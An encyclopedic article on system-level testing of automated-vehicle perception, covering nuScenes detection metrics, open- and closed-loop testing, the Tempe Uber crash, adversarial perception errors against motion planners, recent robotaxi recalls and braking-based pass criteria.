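# Testing machine perception by its effect on the whole system

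## Perception, planning and the two ways of testing them

System-level testing of machine perception judges the sensing software of an automated vehicle or robot by how its errors affect the machine's movement. The machine acts on a computed description of its surroundings, which always differs from reality somewhere. The description may place a parked van half a metre from its true position, or include a cyclist a second late. Many of these errors don't change the driving, but a few lead to a crash. Most methods for telling harmless errors from dangerous ones come from automated driving, though the same problem arises for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway.

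### From the sensor to the brakes

An automated car typically carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which software fuses the raw data from these sensors into a description of the surroundings and passes it to the rest of the system. The sensors and this software make up the perception module. Its output is usually an object list, with one entry for each road user or other movable object nearby, giving its position, size, speed and class ("car", "pedestrian"). Some papers call this list the "world model". The planner is the software that uses the object list to choose a path and a speed, and a controller turns that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands. The vehicle that carries the system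 is called the ego vehicle.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and another car stands still in its lane, 50 m ahead. Laser pulses bounce back from the rear of the stopped car, and the cameras record it too. The perception software groups these signals and adds an entry to the object list: a car, 50 m ahead, speed zero. From that entry the planner works out that the gap is closing at 15 m/s and requests braking. The brakes do not act at once. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, assume 0.3 s from sensor to actuator, in which time the car covers another 4.5 m. For a stationary obstacle, their formula for the constant deceleration that just avoids a collision reduces to

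$$a = \frac{v^2}{2\,(R - v\,t_{\text{react}})}$$

where $v$ is the speed of the ego vehicle, $R$ the distance to the obstacle and $t_{\text{react}}$ the delay. With $v = 15$ m/s, $R = 50$ m and $t_{\text{react}} = 0.3$ s, the answer is about 2.5 m/s², which is moderate braking.

### Kinds of misperception

A misperception is any difference between the object list and reality. Its functional effect is the change it causes in the system's behaviour and safety. Hoss and colleagues divide the uncertainty in an object list into existence, state and classification uncertainty.

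Existence errors come in two forms. If the stopped car has no entry in the list, it is a missed object (a false negative), and the planner has no reason to brake. If the list contains a car where the road is empty, that car is a phantom object (a false positive), and the planner may brake unnecessarily. In recorded data from Boston and Singapore, Kaul and colleagues found a phantom that stayed in the list for 19 seconds, some 20 to 25 m in front of the ego vehicle.

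In a state error, an object is in the list but its position, size, heading or speed is wrong. If the module reports the stopped car at the right place but gives it a forward speed of 5 m/s, the planner computes a closing speed of 10 m/s instead of 15, and the deceleration that seems sufficient falls from 2.5 to about 1.1 m/s². In a classification error, an object has the wrong label. If a pedestrian is listed as a cyclist, for example, the planner may expect that person to move faster, and along a different path, than someone on foot would.

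Lateness overlaps with these categories, since an object reported late is a missed object until the report arrives. At 15 m/s, the moving car travels 15 m during each second of delay. If the module first reports the stopped car one second late, at 35 m, the moving car must brake at 3.7 m/s² to stop in time. If the report is two seconds late, at 20 m, it must brake at 7.3 m/s². Kaul and colleagues take 10 m/s² as the limit of emergency braking, which the car reaches if the first report comes at about 16 m.

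*nuScenes* (2019), which introduced a widely used public dataset of the same name, includes a direct measure of lateness. Its "track initialization duration" is the time from when an object is first recorded as present to when the module first detects it. If the module never detects the object, the duration is the whole time the object is recorded as present. A second measure is the longest gap in tracking an object, because many short gaps may be more acceptable than one that lasts several seconds.

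### Matching the object list to reference data

To count errors, a tester needs reference data, the best available record of what was really there, which many papers call "ground truth". In the nuScenes dataset, it consists of three-dimensional boxes that human annotators placed around objects in 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, at two frames per second. According to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), the team then checked the position and orientation of every box, rendered each scene as a video to find objects the annotators had overlooked, and corrected outliers in size by hand. They also discarded boxes that contained no lidar or radar points. As a result, some of the remaining objects appear in lidar or radar but in none of the cameras, so a module that uses only cameras is penalised for missing objects it could not have detected.

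The tester then matches the reported objects to the real ones. The tester computes the distance between every reported object and every reference object, and an algorithm, usually the Hungarian algorithm, looks for the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. A threshold, which Kaul and colleagues set at 2.0 m between centres, rules out pairs that are too far apart. Each remaining pair counts as a true positive. Unmatched reference objects count as missed, and unmatched reported objects count as phantoms.

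The threshold imposes a sharp cutoff on a continuous position error. If the stopped car is 50 m ahead and the module reports it at 51.9 m, the two match, and the result is one true positive with a position error of 1.9 m. If the module reports it at 52.1 m, the match fails, and the same car produces two errors, a missed object at 50 m and a phantom at 52.1 m. The planner would request almost the same braking in both cases. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that a real planner could cope with an object 2.1 m out of place, and Hoss and colleagues describe the border between state errors and existence errors as fuzzy for this reason.

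Centre distance is one of two common matching rules. The other uses intersection over union (IoU), the volume or area that two boxes share divided by the total they cover. Waymo's *2D Detection* challenge, which concerns boxes in camera images, requires an IoU of 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. *nuScenes* uses centre distance because a small position error can eliminate the overlap for a small object. A pedestrian whose reported box is off by slightly more than a body's width has an IoU of zero, the same as if the module had reported nothing. The choice of rule can change which system ranks higher. In *nuScenes*, a camera-based detector overtook two lidar-based ones on bicycles when the rule changed from IoU to a 2 m centre distance.

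### Precision, recall and the scores built on them

Once matching has sorted the objects, two ratios follow from the numbers of true positives (TP), phantoms (FP) and missed objects (FN):

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the module reported. If a recording contains 100 real objects and the module reports 90, of which 80 match real ones, precision is 80/90, or 0.89, and recall is 80/100, or 0.80.

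Both numbers depend on a setting. A detector attaches a confidence value to each object, and someone must choose the value below which the system drops it. With a lower cut-off, the same detector might report 130 objects, 88 of them real; recall rises to 0.88 and precision falls to 0.68. Average precision (AP) removes the dependence on a single cut-off. The tester sweeps the cut-off through its range, plots precision $p$ against recall $r$, and takes the area under the curve:

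$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

A perfect detector scores 1. The nuScenes version leaves out the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%, which are noisy, and rescales the remaining area. It computes AP separately for each class $c$ in the set of classes $C$ and for each matching threshold $d$ in the set $D$ = {0.5, 1, 2, 4} metres, then averages the results into the mean average precision (mAP):

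$$mAP = \frac{1}{|C|\,|D|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{d \in D} AP_{c,d}$$

Averaging over thresholds makes the cutoff less abrupt. The car that the module placed 2.1 m from its true position fails to match at 0.5, 1 and 2 m but matches at 4 m, so the detection gets partial credit.

AP takes no account of speed or heading. *nuScenes* therefore adds five errors, which it measures only on objects that match within 2 m:

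| Error | What it measures | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Translation (ATE) | distance between the centres on the ground plane | metres |
| Scale (ASE) | 1 minus the IoU, after aligning position and heading | none |
| Orientation (AOE) | difference in heading | radians |
| Velocity (AVE) | difference in velocity | metres per second |
| Attribute (AAE) | share of wrong attributes, such as "sitting" for "standing" | none |

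The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) folds these errors, each averaged over the classes, into one number together with mAP:

$$NDS = \frac{1}{10}\left[\,5\,mAP + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1, E_i)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $E_i$ are the five class-averaged errors. Half of the score comes from finding objects and half from describing them accurately. Any error of 1 or more in its own unit adds nothing to the score, so an average velocity error of 1.2 m/s lowers the score as much as one of 12 m/s.

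The second half of the NDS separates two detectors that *nuScenes* compares. PointPillars, which uses lidar, had an mAP of 30.5% and an NDS of 45.3%. MonoDIS, which uses camera images, had an mAP of 30.4% and an NDS of 38.4%. PointPillars' velocity error averaged 0.32 m/s, which added 6.8 percentage points to its NDS, while MonoDIS's averaged 1.55 m/s and added none.

Average precision, mAP and NDS are module scores, which measure how closely the object list matches reference data, regardless of the consequences of the errors. They are still in everyday use. For example, *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) reports its results under the nuScenes protocol, on a validation set of 6,019 annotated frames with roughly 122,000 objects in range.

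### The four parts of a test

Hoss and colleagues use an earlier scheme by Stellet and colleagues, in which every test has four parts: a criterion, a metric, a scenario and a reference. The criterion is a statement about the system that can be true or false, and the metric expresses it as a number. The scenario is the conditions under which the system runs, and the reference is the knowledge of what an ideal result would have been.

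For the stopped car, the criterion might be that the perception module reports a stationary vehicle in its own lane early enough for moderate braking. The metric could be the distance to the car at the first matched report, with a pass mark of 50 m. The scenario would be an approach at 15 m/s on a straight, dry road in daylight. For the reference, a tester could use annotated boxes or fit the stopped car with a high-precision satellite positioning receiver.

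In public benchmarks, the dataset provider fixes the scenarios, the reference and the metric. Hoss and colleagues observe that the criterion is usually just that a new algorithm should rank above the previous ones. Providers aim to record a varied mix of road users more than dangerous situations.

### Open loop and closed loop

The scenario part of a test can work in two ways, depending on whether the system's output has any influence on what happens next.

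In an open-loop test, a perception error has no effect on what the car senses next. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this kind of evaluation as a run on fixed scenarios, where the model's actions do not affect future states. Suppose a human driver came up behind a stopped car and braked to a halt, and a tester feeds the recorded sensor data to a new version of the perception module. If the module misses the stopped car for the first second, the next frame still shows the road from the human driver's position. The test yields a list of errors, including the one-second miss, and the tester can run the same recording through as many versions of the software as needed. Planners can also be tested open-loop, typically by measuring how far the planned path departs from the one the human driver took.

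In a closed-loop test, the system's commands move the vehicle, and the vehicle's new position determines what the sensors pick up next. During the second in which the stopped car is missing from the object list, the planner keeps the ego vehicle's speed constant and the vehicle travels 15 m, so the next frame shows the stopped car from 35 m away. If the stopped car then appears on the list, the planner can still stop the ego vehicle by braking harder, but if it stays missing for much longer, the cars collide. Other road users can also respond. For example, a driver behind the ego vehicle may have to brake sharply. The loop can run in a simulator, on a test track or on a public road.

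Closed-loop results come in the vocabulary of driving. The protocol of Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in the CARLA driving simulator, is typical, and *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets out its measures. The success rate is the fraction of runs in which the ego vehicle reaches its target without a safety-critical infraction. The driving score also gives credit for part of a route. A single run earns

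$$s = c \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_m$$

where $c$ is the fraction of the route that the vehicle completed, $m$ is the number of infractions, such as a collision or a red light, and each infraction brings a penalty factor $q$ of at most 1. The driving score is the average of $s$ over all runs. A run that covers 80% of its route with one infraction, at a penalty factor of 0.6, earns 0.48. The object list does not enter into the formula.

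Some benchmarks fall between the two. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes NAVSIM as "non-reactive" evaluation. NAVSIM takes real sensor recordings and scores the planned trajectory for safety, progress and comfort, but the other road users move as they did in the recording, whatever the ego vehicle does.

Matching and module scores require an object list that a tester can read. Modular systems provide one, with perception, prediction, planning and control as separate parts that separate teams can build. End-to-end systems are trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving plan, and they may not provide an object list. Many of them keep some internal structure, and Guan and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, the system still produces intermediate outputs, such as objects or occupied space, when it drives. In the second,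 object detection is only an extra training task, and the finished system outputs only a trajectory. In the second case, a tester has no complete object list to compare with reference data and must work from the planned trajectory or the vehicle's motion.

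## Why a perception module's own score cannot settle whether the system is safe

Suppose two perception modules run on the same recording, which contains 1,000 annotated boxes at two frames per second, and each misses 20 boxes, for a recall of 0.98. Module A's misses are scattered among parked cars behind the ego vehicle and don't change the drive. Module B misses a single stopped car in the ego vehicle's own lane for 20 frames in a row, or ten seconds. A vehicle at 15 m/s covers 150 m in that time, and module B's errors end in a crash.

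Giving nearby objects more weight in a perception score is a poor way to account for danger. A car parked beside the ego vehicle matters less than a car stopped farther ahead. The effect of a perception error depends on the ego vehicle's speed and course, how the planner uses the faulty output, and whether anything else in the system compensates for the error.

### Errors that the rest of the vehicle absorbs

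Many systems include a tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next and keeps an object on the planner's list through short gaps. The tracker in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) deletes an object only after a full second without a detection, so a car stays on the list if the detector misses it in one frame. But the tracker also accepts a new object after one detection, so the same delay can keep a phantom that the detector reports in a single frame on the list for up to a second. A score computed on the detector's raw output reflects neither effect.

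Other parts of the system can also limit the harm from a perception error. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes software that could lose track of a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user right next to the vehicle. Zoox ruled out the risk at higher speeds because it considered the loss of tracking highly unlikely while the vehicle is moving, and because if a collision had put the person there, a separate system would detect the impact and notify remote staff. A test of the perception module can measure how often tracking fails in motion, but not whether the impact detector works, since the detector is outside the module.

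### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the system's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

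Uber's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions (its tracking history) and from a "goal" that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. An object in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history.

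| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | System's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none | first detection, with an estimate of speed |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | static | treats her as a new object of unknown velocity |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane, beside the SUV | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and left lane | none |
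| 2.6 | bicycle | static | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the SUV's path | plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane | steering plan no longer possible; holds back braking for 1 s |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane | sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways, so it predicted that she would stay where she was, outside the SUV's path. When it kept a label long enough to build up some history, it used the goal it had assigned her to predict that she would travel along the left lane, which also seemed harmless. The second sensor at first made the prediction worse. The radar had already provided a speed estimate, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 s later, the software treated her as a new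 object with no history or velocity.

The correct label would have helped only somewhat, because Uber's software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed velocity if it kept detecting the person and classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

The SUV was travelling at about 20 m/s and, based on the recorded speeds, was roughly 108 m from the point of impact when the radar first detected the pedestrian. By the formula in the previous section, with the same 0.3 s delay, braking at about 1.9 m/s² from that moment would have stopped the SUV in time. Uber had capped automated braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 s to develop. With these limits and the delay, the SUV needed about 48 m to stop. It was that far from the point of impact about 2.5 s before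 the crash, when the software classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

By the time the software placed her fully in the SUV's path, 1.2 s before impact, braking within those limits could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had designed the system to respond to such emergencies with "action suppression", in which it held back braking for one second while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. Even after the delay, the system did not brake as hard as it was allowed to, because it was designed to do so only when that could prevent a collision. The SUV hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

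Recall would not have shown most of this. The system tracked her for the 5.6 s before impact. If its position estimates were close enough to match and the tester ignored class, she would count as found in every frame, and recall for this pedestrian would be 100%. If the tester scored each class separately, as the nuScenes benchmark does, pedestrian recall would be zero, and many of the same frames would also contain a false detection of a vehicle or bicycle. Neither figure accounts for the predicted path or the one-second delay.

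After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object. That change alone could have altered the predicted path in Tempe without changing any label, and therefore without changing the recall. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. This was Uber's own estimate for software with many changes, so it does not isolate the effect of keeping the history.

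The SUV also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path and walking speed with its own system active. In 17 of them the SUV slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the result is probably optimistic, but it suggests that a second system could have made the same errors in Uber's object list far less harmful.

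The human operator was the last safeguard, and she looked down for five of the final six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

### Near-perfect scores that end in a collision

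In Tempe the class was wrong throughout, so a score for each class would at least have shown a failure. Sadeghi and colleagues at the British company Five AI searched for errors that barely lower the score. They borrowed the idea from research on image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can make the software mislabel a picture. Their "adversarial perception errors" are object lists that score very highly and still make the planner fail.

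They tested two planners in the CARLA simulator. The first, based on optimisation, had to overtake a stationary car, turn left across oncoming traffic and turn right at a junction. The second followed a path and adjusted its speed to the car in front using a standard formula, the Intelligent Driver Model. It had to follow a car at constant speed and follow one that overtakes a stationary vehicle.

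In these simulations, the researchers altered the true positions of the other cars and passed them to the tracker and planner instead of running the detector. For each car in each frame, they could shift the position, turn the heading or delete the detection, but they did not add detections of objects that weren't there.

They first made the system robust to ordinary errors. They used the output of BEVFusion, a camera-and-lidar detector, on the nuScenes dataset to train a perception error model. This statistical model turns a true scene into an object list with realistic errors. They then chose settings under which 100 random samples from the model caused no collision in any of the five scenarios.

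The search for an attack solves, approximately, the problem

$$\max_{\hat y}\; m(\hat y, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(\tau) < 0$$

where $y$ is the sequence of true scenes, $\hat y$ the altered sequence that the tracker and planner receive, and $m$ the perception score, which equals 1 for a perfect match. The symbol $\tau$ stands for the resulting drive. The function $r$ expresses a driving rule as a number, such as the closest distance to another car, and a negative value means that the ego vehicle broke the rule.

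The search begins with large errors and shrinks them. It deletes each car's detections for the whole scenario and records which deletions lead to a collision. For those cars, it uses binary search to find the latest start, and then the earliest end, of a detection gap that still causes the crash. A random search then restores some of the deleted detections, with small errors in position and heading, and keeps a change only if the score rises and the ego vehicle still crashes.

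The researchers ran the search once for the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) and once for a variant, NDS-t. Half of NDS-t is the NDS, and the other half penalises the longest unbroken stretch in which the detector misses a car. They designed the variant because the tracker usually removes brief gaps, so that a long gap does more harm than the same number of scattered misses. These are the results of the search that maximised the NDS:

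| Scenario | Missed / matched detections before random search | Missed / matched detections after it | Mean position error | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a car | 172 / 293 | 148 / 327 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |
| Follow an overtaking car | 69 / 613 | 67 / 615 | 0.00 m | 0.94 |
| Overtake | 63 / 278 | 22 / 706 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Right turn | 70 / 747 | 27 / 600 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
| Left turn | 48 / 330 | 1 / 389 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |

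In the left turn, one missed detection in 390, position errors averaging 6 cm and small heading errors were enough to cause a collision. When the search maximised NDS-t instead, the overtaking attack needed only two missed detections and the right turn six. The errors clustered where the ego vehicle was close to another car, and the data for cars not involved in the collision usually had no errors. Some attacks exploited the tracker by shifting a car's reported position step by step over neighbouring frames.

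Simple car-following was much harder to attack. The planner only has to match the speed of the car ahead, and the search had to remove almost a third of the detections to cause a crash. How much error the system could tolerate therefore depended heavily on the planner's task. A high NDS-t did not guarantee safety either, even though the metric takes some account of the tracker. The search found collisions with an NDS-t of 0.97 or more in four of the five scenarios.

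Most of the attacks scored above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's results on held-out nuScenes scenes. Most of those that maximised NDS-t scored higher than BEVFusion did on any scene in the nuScenes validation set. The percentiles may exaggerate how good the attacked perception was, because the attacks used scripted scenarios with a few cars, while nuScenes contains recordings of city traffic, where high scores are harder to reach. The counts of missed detections do not depend on this comparison.

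According to the perception error model, such errors could plausibly occur on a road. The attacks' likelihoods lay between the 95th and 99th percentiles of those for real detector output. But when the researchers randomly changed an attack, by flipping detections between found and missed and adding noise to the positions, the share of runs that ended in failure fell quickly while the score stayed high. Each attack is therefore fairly isolated among harmless sequences with similar scores, and a tester who had only the score could not distinguish it from them.

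These failures may also be rare because they are isolated, and Sadeghi and colleagues could not compute their total probability. A hundred collision-free samples per scenario cannot rule out a collision that happens once in a thousand drives. The experiments also covered only cars and used a simple tracker. The other cars followed fixed paths whatever the ego vehicle did, though the researchers saw very little difference when they let the full simulation respond. The result proves that a high NDS does not guarantee safe driving. It does not estimate how often high-scoring perception leads to a crash, and scores and driving quality may still be correlated on average.

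### No complete list of what to perceive

A longer list of module requirements, covering stable class labels, short gaps and accurate positions near the ego vehicle, would still be incomplete, as Hoss and colleagues explain. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, relies on engineers being able to specify everything a component must do. According to the literature they review, this is impossible for perception that learns from examples, except in the sense that the training data define the task. If nobody can write the full specification, no test can verify that the module meets it.

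It is hard to write a complete specification for "pedestrian". Engineers can list people who stand, walk or sit, in different clothes and weather, and still leave out a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. ISO/PAS 21448, a companion standard on hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, calls for manufacturers to identify "triggering events", such as bad weather or poor reflections, that can set off dangerous behaviour. Its list of things to check in a perception module is explicitly incomplete. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, lets manufacturers choose how to test, but they must present arguments and evidence for each safety claim.

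The same objection applies in part to tests of the whole vehicle, because nobody can list every situation a car will meet and a driving test covers only a sample. But a tester can state the criterion for the whole vehicle without listing every object it might meet. "The car does not hit anything" covers a cyclist, a fallen tree and an object that no engineer thought of. A criterion for the module, such as "the module reports everything relevant", needs a definition of "relevant", which depends on what the vehicle is about to do.

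### Seeing, interpreting and responding in the 2026 recalls

Even when a vehicle does the wrong thing, it can be hard to tell from outside whether it failed to detect the hazard, misinterpreted it or responded badly. Manufacturers write their own recall reports, and NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect. Zoox and Waymo left that field blank in their 2026 robotaxi recall reports on smoke, construction zones and flooding. The remaining evidence of the cause is in each report's defect description, chronology and remedy.

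Zoox recalled the software on its 105 robotaxis in July 2026 because it "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". The chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes one event, on 20 June, when an empty vehicle drove into a fire scene that was hidden by smoke and had no cones around it. The vehicle then braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. A remote operator guided it back out.

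Zoox's wording and the late braking suggest that the vehicle failed to detect the danger in time. But Zoox put "detect" and "respond" in one phrase, which leaves unclear which of the two failed. It also wrote that the new software "enhances existing capability", so the old software could already handle smoke to some extent. Zoox did not state whether the smoke, a fire engine or something else finally made the vehicle brake. A score that counts cars, pedestrians and cyclists would not show whether detection failed, because smoke is not one of these and has no clear edge for an annotator to draw a box around.

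A recall report from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, on driving in freeway construction zones leaves the cause open. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo says the software put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The chronology is more definite about six events in Phoenix in April, when the vehicles "did not recognize" signs that closed a ramp and drove past them. However, "recognize" could refer to either seeing the signs or interpreting them. For seven events in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, in which vehicles drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, Waymo again gave both explanations without choosing between them.

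Waymo's remedy covered both possibilities. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made the vehicle slow down when it detected that it might be in one. All the affected vehicles had the update by 29 June, but Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, according to the new recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None of these incidents involved a collision. Waymo stopped driving on freeways and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles while it was still developing the final remedy. The accounts do not show whether the same fault had persisted or a different one had caused the same behaviour.

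The second November recall concerned hand signals from police and other emergency workers. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it came after a collision in which a Waymo vehicle followed an officer's directions and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. The vehicle had presumably detected the signal and interpreted it correctly, since it followed the directions. Once the view was blocked, the system may have dropped the officer from its object list, or kept the officer on the list but dropped the instruction.

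A frame-by-frame score could miss this failure. The nuScenes dataset excludes boxes that contain no lidar or radar points, so a fully hidden officer could be missing from both reference data like this and the object list. The module would then receive no penalty for the frames in which the vehicle needed to keep track of the officer from memory.

Waymo's flood recall in May is a clear example of a system detecting a hazard and responding badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty vehicle that met deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. The vehicle detected "potentially untraversable flood water" but drove on at reduced speed. A test of the perception module alone could have recorded the detection as a success.

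The defect in Waymo's school bus recall was similar. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described vehicles that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went out or the stop arm retracted. The vehicles had evidently detected the bus at first, though the description does not rule out that they later misread its lights or arm.

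### What module tests do well

The blank fields in the recall reports are also a reason to test the module by itself. When a vehicle drives into a closed lane, its path alone does not show whether the cones were missing from the object list. Engineers can find out by comparing the list with reference data, and the company then knows which team has to fix the problem. Hoss and colleagues report that, according to NHTSA's framework for testing automated driving systems, it is much easier to assess how well a vehicle detects and responds to objects by testing its perception output than by testing its trajectory alone. The output shows at what range the system detects an obstacle and whether it gets the obstacle's class, position and size right.

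Module tests are also easy to repeat under identical conditions. When two versions of the software process the same frames, a tester can trace every difference in their object lists to the software. In a closed loop, the two versions soon receive different frames, so the tester can no longer compare them frame by frame.

A drive can end without a collision even when the perception module has a serious fault. If the woman in Tempe had stepped into the road a few seconds later, the SUV would have passed before she reached its lane. Its object list would have contained the same unstable labels, but the SUV would have passed a driving test. Uber's test vehicles had covered that route about 50,000 times before the crash. Searching recorded object lists for objects whose class kept changing might have exposed the fault without anyone being harmed, if such an object had appeared.

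Standards reflect the value of measuring perception on its own. According to Hoss and colleagues, UL 4600 requires a manufacturer who claims that perception works acceptably to report at least the rates of missed and phantom objects. A United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping on highways sets a minimum field of view and suggests tests with small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcycles, near its edges.

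A module test can also be enough to reject a system. If the module regularly reports stopped vehicles too late for emergency braking, no planner can brake in time.

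## Setting the pass criterion from the driving task

How late is too late depends on the vehicle's speed and on how hard it may brake. Solving the braking formula from the first section for distance gives the range at which the module must report a stationary obstacle:

$$R = v\,t_{\text{react}} + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the ego vehicle travels 10 m in the half second between the perception system's report and the start of braking. Firm braking at 6 m/s² takes another 33 m, for a total of 43 m. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 67 m, for a total of 77 m. The tester can therefore set two pass marks for a stopped car in the ego vehicle's lane. The system must report the car at least 43 m away to avoid a crash, and at least 77 m away to avoid one without alarming the passengers.

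Detecting the stopped car one second late shortens the distance left for stopping by 20 m. If the report comes at 57 m instead of 77 m, the vehicle must brake at 4.3 m/s² instead of 3 m/s², which only makes the ride less comfortable. If the report comes at 23 m instead of 43 m, 13 m remain when the brakes engage. Stopping in that distance would take 15 m/s², which exceeds the emergency-braking limit of 10 m/s². If the vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the stopped car at about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h).

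The required range also grows faster than speed. At 30 m/s it is 90 m for firm braking and 165 m for gentle braking. A 5% descent reduces deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², which increases the required range from 43 m to 46 m. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* examines such complications and identifies changes in conditions during hard braking as an especially difficult case.

A single detection range cannot be the requirement for every road. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, call for a range for each scenario, with limits on uncertainty and timing. For pedestrians, they would also list the conditions that affect detection, such as lighting, clothing and how much of the person is hidden.

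### Ghosts and misses

Most road users are moving, and many are not in the ego vehicle's lane, so a tester needs a more general definition of danger. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and automated driving systems, and wanted to turn rules such as "keep a safe distance" into formulas. For one car following another, the smallest safe distance in RSS is

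$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car, $\rho$ its response time, $a$ the most it might accelerate during that time, and $b_r$ the braking it is sure to apply afterwards. The front car has speed $v_f$ and brakes at $b_f$ at most. If the front car is stationary and $a$ is zero, the formula reduces to the detection range above.

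With $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_r$ = 6 m/s² and $b_f$ = 8 m/s², an ego vehicle at 20 m/s must stay at least 47 m behind a stopped car but only 22 m behind a car that is also moving at 20 m/s. RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. A situation is dangerous when the vehicles are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the ego vehicle must then make a "proper response", such as braking.

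This defines which perception errors matter. A safety-critical miss is a dangerous situation that the object list makes appear safe, and a safety-critical ghost is a safe situation that it makes appear dangerous. Both terms describe situations, so a phantom object is not always a safety-critical ghost. A phantom on a distant pavement, for example, calls for no response.

A miss can also occur when every object is on the list. Suppose a stopped car is 44 m ahead and the module reports it at the right place but moving away at 10 m/s. The required distance falls from 47 m to 41 m, so the planner treats a dangerous gap as safe. An object can also be absent from the list without causing a miss. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) gives the example of an object 50 m off the side of the road, which would not have changed what the vehicle had to do. Weast, an engineer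 at Intel and Mobileye, argues that such an error should not count as a sensing failure.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye warn that braking suddenly for a ghost at high speed can be dangerous if there is a car behind. Weast considers unnecessary braking merely uncomfortable as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but observes in the same paper that human drivers often follow too closely. A criterion for real traffic therefore has to count ghosts as well as missed objects.

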